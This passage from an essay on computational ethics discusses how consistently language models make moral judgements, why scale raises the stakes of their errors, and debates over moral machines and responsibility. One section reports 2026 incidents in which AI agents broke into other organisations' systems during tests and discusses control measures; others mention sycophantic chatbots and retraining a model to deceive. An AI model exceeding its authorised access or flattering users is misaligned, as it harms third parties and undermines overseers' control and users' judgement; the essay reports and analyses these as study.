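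MORPH-1K found stability and Libert and colleagues found large swings, more likely because the tasks differed than because one study used better models. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were tested in both. A model can list the same considerations every time but weigh them differently, and so change its decision. Results with irrelevant emotional stories fit this explanation. The stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent in a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, but when Kilov and colleagues used the same stories as noise in MORPH-1K, the lists of features stayed much the same.

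Current models therefore seem better at recognising moral considerations than at weighing them consistently. This conclusion is tentative because the similarity score could be missing real changes in the lists.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a good answer. When a question divides the public 55 to 45, Russo and colleagues would give the best score to a model that splits its verdicts in the same proportion. Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is how often the model picks one of the options, so the same model would score 0.01 out of 1. No model can satisfy both standards on such a question, so a developer has to decide first whether the model should represent a population or act on a settled view.

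A more informative experiment would combine the tasks by having the same models list the considerations in a case, weigh them and decide. Researchers would present each case in many wordings and change the relevant facts one at a time. They could then see whether a decision changed because the model missed a consideration, weighed it differently or ignored its own reasoning. Lay people and philosophers should take the same test, because without their results researchers can't tell how much inconsistency is normal.

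## Why the field matters more as AI systems gain influence

A model whose moral judgments change with the wording of a question does little damage in a laboratory, but it can do much more when it advises millions of people, ranks patients for a hospital or acts unsupervised on a company's computers. Researchers in computational ethics have long argued that the field becomes more important as machines do more on their own.

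### From free machines to whole societies

Rosalind Picard, who heads MIT's Affective Computing group, gave the claim its best-known wording: "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards." Later writers usually trace the sentence to her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, and MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong* quotes her saying it to *1843*, The Economist's magazine.

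Allen and colleagues argued in 2006 that the field matters because engineers often can't predict what a complex autonomous system will do in a new situation, so they can't block every harmful action in advance. The system itself would have to recognise that an action could cause harm and choose another. A toaster doesn't need this ability. It can also hurt people without being to blame, but it can fail in only a few ways, and engineers can guard against each of them.

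James Moor, who described four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, came to the same view. In 2007 he wrote that designers would have to build more ethical considerations into robots as the robots became more autonomous. In 2009 he added "like it or not" to this claim, and cited the growing use of armed drones near civilians as one reason.

These writers mostly had individual machines in mind, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied the argument to whole societies in a 2020 essay. The essay rated research fields by how much they could help prevent catastrophes as bad as human extinction. Critch observed that most alignment research concerns one AI system and the person or institution it serves. If that research succeeded, companies would sell obedient AI systems widely, and huge numbers of them would interact too fast for people to monitor. For example, two shops' pricing programs could each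 serve their owners perfectly and still settle on prices that cheat customers.

Critch concluded that algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, using principles that society broadly accepts, which he calls an algorithmic social contract. He therefore gave 7 out of 10 for helpfulness to computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine many people's views into one decision, and 1 out of 10 to learning what an individual user prefers. He calls the scores entirely subjective, and they depend on his forecast that developers will solve the problem of serving individual users and then sell the solution to almost anyone.

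Freedom alone doesn't create a need for moral standards, though. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its designers may not know its next move, but that causes no moral problem because its moves affect only the game. So the argument is stronger if it is about influence. An AI system's influence depends on how many decisions it makes or shapes, how much is at stake in them, and how little human review they receive.

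### The argument in four premises

The modern form of the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems make or shape more and more consequential decisions.
2. Some of these decisions contain moral choices, even when nobody states them.
3. As the number of decisions grows, people correct a smaller share of the mistakes, and more of the mistakes coincide.
4. Stating moral norms explicitly, and testing whether systems follow them, reduces the mistakes.

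If all four claims are true, research on stating and testing norms prevents more harm as AI systems gain influence. This doesn't imply that anyone should hand moral decisions to machines, since the same research might show that machines are unfit to make them.

### How far AI systems already reach

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cited sales figures to show that robots were entering hospitals and armies. Companies around the world bought 41,060 professional service robots in 2015, 25 per cent more than the year before. Software has since spread much faster. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Only 1.9 per cent of these messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that is around 340 million a week. People probably raise many other moral questions while asking about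 work, health or money.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Large companies are also starting to use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

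But a system can have many users and little influence. McKinsey also found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating earnings had stayed at 37 per cent. Many systems only inform a human decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. The operator still decides what to do. Corti's influence therefore depends on how often operators would have decided differently without it, which the number of calls it analyses doesn't measure.

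Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley case. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice, whichever side it took. In the footbridge case, the advice changed the majority judgement. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Yet 80 per cent of participants believed they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

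The study used an early chatbot and an imaginary train, so the results don't show how people would act when something real was at stake. A later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), came closer by having some participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version became surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

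People already rate chatbots' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Because so many people trust the models, Kierans and colleagues consider it important to find out what tests of moral reasoning measure, whether or not that trust is justified. Joshua May, the philosopher interviewed by UAB Reporter, objects to calling this moral expertise, because people were rating how good the advice sounded. But how the advice sounds matters a great deal to the argument from influence, because someone who trusts advice and doesn't notice its effect is unlikely to correct it.

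The evidence for the first premise is strong for advice, since a huge number of people use AI for it and experiments have found that it affects people's judgements. The evidence is weaker for decisions that AI systems make alone, since adoption figures rarely show whether a person or the system makes the final decision.

### Moral choices that nobody states

Allen and colleagues recount that Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer treated a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious and blocked it. He phoned the company, and an employee removed the block.

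The fraud-detection program contained no moral rule, but somebody had to decide how suspicious a purchase must be before the program blocks it. If it blocks every purchase with at least a 10 per cent chance of fraud, then at that threshold it inconveniences nine honest customers for every thief it stops. Choosing the threshold means weighing customers' inconvenience against the cost of the theft. The stakes are low at a petrol station, but Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated system refused one of their relatives a life-saving operation.

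Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. Health systems applied such programs to about 200 million Americans a year. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

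The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would rise to 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had equal chances.

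The program did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, as its designers intended, but they were wrong to treat cost as a measure of need.

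Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A hospital's microwave is in such a situation every day, but nobody thinks it needs ethics. The risk program differs from the microwave, even though it officially only forecast spending, because the hospital used the forecasts to decide whom to help. Whoever chose cost as the target had therefore made a moral choice for every patient. This supports the second premise without implying that the program itself should have done any moral reasoning.

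A sceptic could reply that laws and professional rules already settle most moral questions of this kind. A self-driving car must stop at a red light, a surgeon needs consent, and a bank may not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race. A programmer following such rules needs legal advice more than moral theory. Regulators also catch up with new practices. After the study appeared, New York's regulators told the owner of the company that sold the program either to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by such tools.

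This objection is right about many everyday decisions, so probably only a small share of decisions raise an open moral question. Some still do, because laws usually forbid some answers but allow several others. A hospital might reasonably give extra care to the sickest patients, to those who would benefit most, or to those whose emergencies would cost the least to prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Both targets look neutral, and a hospital has to choose one before its program can rank patients.

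### What scale does to mistakes

A simple formula shows how the first three premises fit together. The expected harm from mistakes that nobody corrects is:

H = N · q · e · (1 − r) · s

N is the number of decisions in some period, such as a day, q is the share of those decisions that involve a morally significant choice, and e is the rate at which the system gets those choices wrong. People or other programs catch a share r of the mistakes in time, and each mistake they miss does an amount of harm s. N, s and 1 − r correspond to the three parts of influence.

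The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day (N) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share with a moral choice (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught (r) | 90% | 50% |
| Harm per uncaught error (s) | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected uncorrected harm** | **0.2** | **10,000** |
| Harm avoided by halving the error rate | 0.1 | 5,000 |

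The large system makes 10,000 times as many decisions as the small one, and people miss five times as large a share of its errors, so it does 50,000 times as much uncorrected harm. Research that halves the error rate therefore prevents 50,000 times as much harm in the large system, although it might cost about the same.

The assumption that people catch a smaller share of the large system's errors is plausible, because human review is hard to expand. A team that can review 9,000 decisions a day can check 90 per cent of the small system's decisions but fewer than one in 10,000 of the large system's. Catching even half of the large system's errors would take automated checks and many complaints. People complain only if they notice, and most of the participants advised by ChatGPT apparently did not.

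Harm from one decision can also spread to other decisions. Awad and colleagues imagine a kidney exchange whose health rule puts poorer patients at a disadvantage. Untreated kidney failure then affects these patients' thinking, so they do worse when they apply for jobs. The employers might be entirely fair and still pass the disadvantage on. In the formula, this makes s larger than it would seem from one system alone.

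The formula counts harms but not benefits, which also grow with the number of decisions. It measures every harm in the same unit, although moral theories disagree about how to compare a privacy violation with a delayed operation. The system's total should also often be compared with the harm caused by the people who would otherwise decide. If people got 4 per cent of the large system's moral choices wrong and others caught half their errors, the harm would be 20,000, and switching to the AI system would halve it. A large total is therefore not by itself evidence that a system makes things worse, though there is still reason to lower the error rate further.

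A more direct challenge to the third premise is that a shared system can be *easier* to correct. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who studied the hospital program, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. No training course could have changed the habits of thousands of doctors so quickly. The test used stored records, however, so it doesn't show how many patients later got better care.

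Mullainathan is right that the fault is easy to repair once somebody has found it, but finding it took much longer. The hospital records were from 2013 to 2015, the study appeared in 2019, and until then the program had looked successful because its cost forecasts were accurate. A flaw that does 10,000 units of harm a day and takes 100 days to find will have done a million units by then, even if engineers can remove it in an afternoon. Scale therefore seems to make individual mistakes harder to catch and their common cause easier to remove, provided that someone is looking for it.

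### When many decisions fail together

The formula gives an average, and two situations with the same average can be very different. Suppose a thousand doctors each make one decision, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of error. The expected number of errors is 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4, so the total will usually be between 11 and 29.

Now suppose one model makes all thousand decisions and its errors all coincide, so it has a 98 per cent chance of getting every decision right and a 2 per cent chance of getting every one wrong. The expected number of errors is still 20, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140.

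Real models fall between these extremes, because whatever misleads the model is present in only some cases. But even if the correlation between any two errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 44, ten times the figure for the independent doctors.

A thousand simultaneous errors might be easier to notice than 20 scattered ones, but when decision-makers share the same errors, the people affected lose the chance of a second opinion. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject about 6 qualified applicants in a million. If they all use the same model and so make the same errors, all ten will reject 300,000 in a million.

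Several studies have looked for this pattern:

- **Shared training data.** Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. Building different systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.
- **Commercial systems.** Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined systems that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. Some people got a wrong result from every available system. When a system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly.
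- **Language models.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time.

AI systems will fail on some of the same cases even without shared components, because some cases are hard for everyone. Most speech systems, and probably most listeners, will misunderstand a mumbled recording. Toups and colleagues partly addressed this with images of skin disease. They found racial differences in which people were misclassified by every model, but the human experts' judgements did not show the same differences, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Still, most of this research concerns classification errors with a known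 right answer, so it is good evidence that AI systems fail together but less direct evidence that they make the same *moral* mistakes.

Critch makes a related calculation for disasters that must never happen. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, which he calls a modest number given the world's population. To be 55 per cent sure that none causes a disaster, society would need each operation to be 99.99994 per cent safe on average, since 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55. Few moral mistakes are disasters of that sort. A wrongly refused loan, for example, is bad but leaves time to learn from it. Critch's standard therefore suits the rare decisions that allow no second chance and would be far too strict for everything else.

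### Whether explicit norms reduce mistakes

The fourth premise has the least evidence. It is plausible, because people can find a mistake in a stated norm before anyone uses it. To apply the norm "Give extra care to the patients who need it most," a designer has to define need, and others can then object that cost is a poor measure of it. The manufacturer's change of target is probably the best example of an explicit norm reducing moral error in a system that hospitals used, although nobody involved described the work as computational ethics.

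The premise also depends on testing. Haas and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper May co-wrote, argue that showing a model to be morally competent "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". But current tests can't establish competence. Nobody seems to have tested the premise directly by giving some users a system with explicit, tested norms and others the same system without them, then comparing the harm.

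Explicit norms can also spread a single mistake across many decisions. Twenty doctors using their own judgement will make many different mistakes. If their hospital replaces that judgement with one written rule, and the rule is wrong, every decision will contain the same mistake. Using a single rule to lower the average error rate may therefore also make errors more correlated. This is a good reason to test a norm more thoroughly the more widely a system will apply it.

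Success in computational ethics could even increase total harm. Allen and colleagues expected moral decision-making to let companies use machines where they would otherwise seem too risky, and counted this as a benefit. Critch makes a similar prediction about alignment research but considers it a danger because society would have less time to agree on rules for AI. By the formula, if the error rate halves and companies respond by using the system for three times as many decisions, the uncorrected harm rises by half. The benefits would probably rise too, so companies might still be right to expand its use. But better norms don't guarantee less harm if nobody limits how people use the systems.

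### Safety and incentives

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think much of the problem is ordinary safety. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors from closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over the blades, but nobody proposed giving either machine moral reasoning. When engineers can't make a machine safe everywhere, they restrict where people may use it, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should say "safe" instead of "moral".

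Restrictions are often the simplest solution. A hospital that doesn't let its chatbot discharge patients doesn't need to teach it when a discharge would be wrong. But a restriction works only if designers can specify the harm in advance, which is much easier for a blade touching a hand than for an unfair queue. The hospital risk program posed no direct physical danger, but safety features couldn't make it fair, because that required people to decide which patients had the strongest claim to help.

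Incentives are a harder problem, because a company can know exactly what its system should do and still profit from something else. Users in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred the chatbot that flattered them, so a developer who trains a model to please its users has a commercial reason to ignore a norm of honest advice, however precise that norm is.

Governments and the public can demand that AI systems be fair or accountable, but a company can reply that nobody knows how. Critch suggests that once researchers publish a working method, that excuse becomes less believable and legislators find it easier to turn the demand into law. He wants computer scientists to anticipate such demands 10 to 30 years ahead, without exaggerating how complete their solutions are. On this view, computational ethics can matter even to companies that have no interest in it, but only where governments are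 willing to regulate.

### The agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 several AI developers reported that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems now take consequential actions without a person approving each step. Whether they also support the fourth premise depends on what caused them.

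Breaking into someone else's computer is illegal almost everywhere, and no major moral theory is needed to explain why an agent shouldn't do it to finish a test. So the incidents don't look like hard moral dilemmas. At least three different failures could produce the same action:

| What went wrong | What would help most |
|---|---|
| The agent took a real computer for part of a simulation | Clearer test conditions, and training in when to stop and check |
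| The agent represented the action as forbidden, but training had rewarded finishing the task more strongly | Different rewards in training |
| The agent had access to a network it should never have reached | Better security |

The first is partly a failure of moral competence, since whether a target is real is about the most important moral feature of an attack. The other two are not failures to work out what is right. To help tell these kinds of failure apart, investigators could describe the action to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether it is acceptable. If the model condemns what it did as an agent, teaching it more ethics probably won't change much. Snoswell and colleagues claim that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, which suggests that this result would be common.

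Explicit norms could still help a little to prevent such actions. A developer can write "never contact a system that isn't on this list" as a rule and have a separate program check every step against it. But the rule's moral content is trivial, and security engineers have to solve the difficult part, which is making sure the agent can't bypass the program. The incidents therefore support the case for stronger control over agents better than they support the claim that better machine ethics is the most urgent need.

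For other decisions, control depends on having a norm. In the large system, raising the share of errors caught from 50 to 75 per cent would prevent as much harm as halving the error rate, but hiring more reviewers helps only if they can recognise the errors. Reviewers can easily recognise a break-in, but to recognise an unfair ranking of patients they need to know what a fair one would be. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could use their own judgement about which patients to enrol, but they corrected only a small part of the program's bias.

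## Whether moral decisions should be left to machines

Critics of moral machines often have in mind a robot that makes life-and-death decisions by itself, but most systems in use do something less drastic. People can delegate to software in at least four degrees:

| Degree | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Obeys limits that people set in advance | A cash machine that caps daily withdrawals |
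| Advice | Informs or advises a person, who decides | Corti, which estimates whether an emergency caller is having a heart attack |
| Reviewed decisions | Decides, but a person can check and reverse the decision | A card company's program that blocks a purchase until the customer phones |
| Unreviewed decisions | Decides, and nobody can step in before it takes effect | A self-driving car choosing where to steer in the last second before a crash |

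The American program that chose patients for extra care combined two of these degrees: it qualified the top 3 per cent automatically and only advised doctors about others. A system can also move from one degree to another without a change to its code. If emergency operators began to send an ambulance whenever Corti raised the alarm, and never otherwise, Corti would in effect be making the decision.

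### The case for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond matters of safety, without real-time input from a human user. They reject every reason they found for building one and call for a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim they can reason ethically, though academics could continue to study them. They therefore object to software that makes moral decisions, whether or not a person reviews those decisions. They accept fixed limits on what a robot can do, and software that advises people, such as Corti.

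Two replies followed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, eight machine ethicists and commentators answered separately and often disagreed with each other. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended artificial moral agents for some purposes but not others.

Machine ethicists often say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a robot in a care home doesn't need moral reasoning any more than a therapy dog does. The dog could hurt someone, but its trainers only make sure it is safe and reliable. The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, reply that the machines they consider inevitable are autonomous ones whose actions matter ethically. They would still keep people involved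 in decisions where the ethics is disputed.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa has a better reply. If a task requires moral judgement, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine. Corti has no moral role because it does only part of the operator's job. Society can ban self-driving cars, ignore the moral side of driving, or build moral constraints into the cars, and Fossa prefers the last option. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that a car has to reason about ethics. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thinks that cars in trolley-type dilemmas should simply comply with the law, which makes the moral part a fixed limit.

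### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan list three situations where the safety features and restrictions that van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer would fall short:

- The machine would have to act to prevent harm, as when someone falls into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

Even then, they think a machine needs moral reasoning only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This condition rules out more cases than they suggest. One of their examples is a robotic triage nurse, but such a robot would usually have time to call a human nurse. The Andersons' EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine, handles some refusals by notifying an overseer.

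Cars are the clear exception, because nobody can take over in the last second. Robbins later proposed "enveloping" such machines, the way a dishwasher confines dishwashing to a box. For cars, the box would be a set of roads closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could lead to more deaths, since people would still be driving everywhere else. They are right if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, which can be determined from accident statistics.

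Fixed limits also cause moral problems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and needs to escape a violent partner, but whose car won't start if its driver has been drinking. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car without moral reasoning would strand her every time. But designers could give the car an emergency override that alerts the police, which would help her without requiring moral reasoning from the car.

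A designer can give a machine some discretion within fixed limits. Adam Poulsen, first author of the *Responses*, describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, out of respect for their independence, but takes back control when it is about to hit something. The safety rule always has priority, so a bad judgement about independence can do only limited damage.

### Trust, better judgement and self-knowledge

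Some machine ethicists argue that people would trust robots more if the robots had morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom the public is supposed to trust: the algorithm, its designers or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan distinguish between relying on something because it is predictable and trusting someone because you understand why they act. Giving machines moral reasoning might increase this kind of trust but make the machines harder to rely on. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust doesn't count for or against moral machines in general, so the critics have largely succeeded in rebutting the argument from trust.

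A more ambitious claim is that machines could reason about morality better than people, because they don't get tired, frightened or biased. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that "better" requires a standard of moral truth, and that every account of how people could know such truths faces serious objections. Consistent judgments wouldn't help if they were consistently wrong, and if a machine produced a moral truth that nobody had thought of, people would have to take it on faith.

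Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a child and hitting a tree. The driver can only act on instinct, whereas a car's computer might have time to weigh moral considerations. They think we can call the machine's decision better for this reason without assuming any moral truths. But a computer that carefully applies a bad principle could do worse than a driver who simply brakes. Still, they are right that people can compare decisions without a complete moral theory. A soldier who loots a village fails by almost any standard, including his own army's, and a machine that never looted would be better in that respect.

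Cox (2026) argues that uncertainty about norms weakens arguments both for and against replacing human judges with machines. Human judges can't provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so this demand is no reason to prefer human judges. But the same uncertainty undermines the claim that machines would decide better.

The last reason is that people would learn about morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which depends on emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history. This is their weakest argument, because researchers can model human reasoning directly, as the work on universalisation did. Formosa and Ryan also point out that the Andersons credit MedEthEx with finding a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. But this kind of learning requires only research,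 which the moratorium would allow.

### Whether to stop the sales

Winfield called the moratorium premature in 2019 because nobody had started developing such machines commercially. If they ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first and stricter regulation than for ordinary robots. His objection is out of date if the moratorium covers software, because companies now sell language models that give moral advice. Some also publish the moral principles they train the models on.

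The proposal is hard to apply to these products. If it covers only what companies claim, a company could stop calling its model "ethical" on its website and keep selling the same model. If it covers what the models can do, it would ban almost every general-purpose chatbot, because they all discuss moral questions.

The argument also has a gap, because poor reasons for building something don't show that nobody should sell it. Many products on sale are unnecessary, and a ban requires evidence of harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do name some harms, including that calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe it cares about them. People do tend to attribute minds to machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people may respond to a computer as if it had a human mind even when they know it is a computer. But a rule against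 misleading advertising would address the label more directly than a ban on sales.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue most convincingly against the general claim that machines in moral situations need moral reasoning, while Formosa and Ryan are most convincing when they defend particular machines for particular jobs. Their position allows for banning some moral machines, which they suggest might include autonomous weapons.

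### Who answers for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen and controlled it. When a machine learns from experience, its designers may be unable to foresee what it will do, and its user may be unable to control it. The machine can't deserve blame either, at least if blame requires consciousness or free will. So a machine could do serious harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

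The gap is widest for decisions that nobody reviews. It hardly affects fixed limits, because a person chose them. It may not affect advice much either, as long as the person advised has the time and knowledge to reject it.

Human oversight of a machine sometimes only gives people someone to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so was a system that depended on one person watching a road for hours with almost nothing to do. The anthropologist Madeleine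 Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

Formosa and Ryan think that regulation can close most gaps. Legislators can make manufacturers or owners legally responsible in advance, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite they didn't intend. One proposal they discuss is a compulsory tax or insurance for everyone who uses a self-driving car. These schemes ensure that victims receive compensation, but they don't give anyone a particular person to blame, so they leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

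How much that matters is debatable. People already accept that some harms, such as a rare reaction to a properly tested vaccine, call for compensation without punishment. Many apparent gaps also disappear on inspection. Nobody could have predicted which patients the hospital program would overlook, but its designers could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. A written norm helps because investigators can find out who wrote it, when, and who approved it.

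### Obeying a verdict without its reasons

Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* describes a hypothetical couple, Ann and Greg, who consult an app about whether to have a child. If the app advises them not to and they obey without knowing why, they seem to have made some kind of mistake, even if the advice is right.

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people should aim to understand why acts are right or wrong, as well as to have true beliefs about right and wrong. Understanding is also useful in practice. If the app's reason was that Ann and Greg couldn't afford a child, its advice may no longer apply once Greg finds a better job, but they won't realize this if they don't know the reason. Robert Sparrow, in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), adds that a dilemma belongs to a particular person, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the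 life of whoever gives it, and a machine has no such life to draw on.

This objection applies most directly to advice, and to review when the reviewer approves whatever the machine recommends. It barely applies to fixed limits, since the people who set them can give their reasons.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka extends the worry to decisions about other people. She argues that judges, doctors and citizens have obligations to the people they decide about. Outsourcing high-stakes decisions, in her view, risks degrading the dignity of both the people subject to the decisions and those who outsource them, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

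Defenders can reply that people often defer to others on moral questions, as when a hospital consults its ethics committee or someone asks a wiser friend for advice. If a machine were more reliable, ignoring it could harm other people. Formosa and Ryan call it "morally perverse" to refuse to create better decision-makers just so that people can keep making worse choices themselves.

This reply works better for some decisions than for others. Ann and Greg have to live with their choice and explain it to each other, so a verdict without reasons doesn't help them much. A patient who needs a kidney has more reason to care whether the ranking is fair than whether a human produced it. But a patient who is refused one may reasonably want to hear the reasons from someone who can reconsider the decision. A hospital could provide that by making a doctor answerable for each refusal, even if software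 produces the ranking.

### Losing the skill

If people stop making moral decisions, they may become worse at making them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, called this moral deskilling in 2015. Formosa and Ryan accept the danger but think it arises only if moral machines become widespread and people hand them much of their moral work. They add that people could still practise moral decision-making in their relationships, through novels and in video games. Their first point is less reassuring now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

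There is little direct evidence on whether relying on AI weakens moral skills, but there is some evidence from medicine about other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When they worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so the fall may have had another cause. Spotting growths is also a visual skill, and the ability to weigh a patient's wishes against their health may not fade in the same way.

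Advice can be designed to exercise people's judgement. A hospital could ask its ethics committee to record a provisional decision before it sees the machine's recommendation. A chatbot could list the considerations on each side and ask what the user thinks before it offers a verdict. These steps take time, and users who want a quick answer may go elsewhere.

### Turning an ethical machine around

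In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed that a machine that represents right and wrong is easy to corrupt. Their robot knew the right answer in a guessing game and could help the player, which was a second robot. To help, it had to predict what the player would do and work out which outcome would be good for the player. With small changes to how it evaluated outcomes, the same robot competed with the player or deliberately made the player lose. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one.

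*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) likewise includes the risk that someone could turn an ethical machine into an unethical one. Language models have the same weakness. A developer who trains a model to be honest using comparisons between answers could train it to deceive by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The objection also applies to machines that only give advice, since an altered one could steer thousands of people. An attacker can also simply delete a machine's fixed limits.

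But the danger comes from the ability to predict what will help or hurt someone, and AI systems acquire this ability for many purposes besides ethics. A sales chatbot that can tell what a lonely customer wants to hear already has it. Refusing to build ethical machines would therefore prevent only some of the misuse. The objection is still a good reason to give ethical machines the same protections as any other dangerous system, such as control over who can change them and new tests after every change. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves support building ethical robots, but they think engineering can't prevent misuse without legislation.

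### Whether anyone can measure moral success

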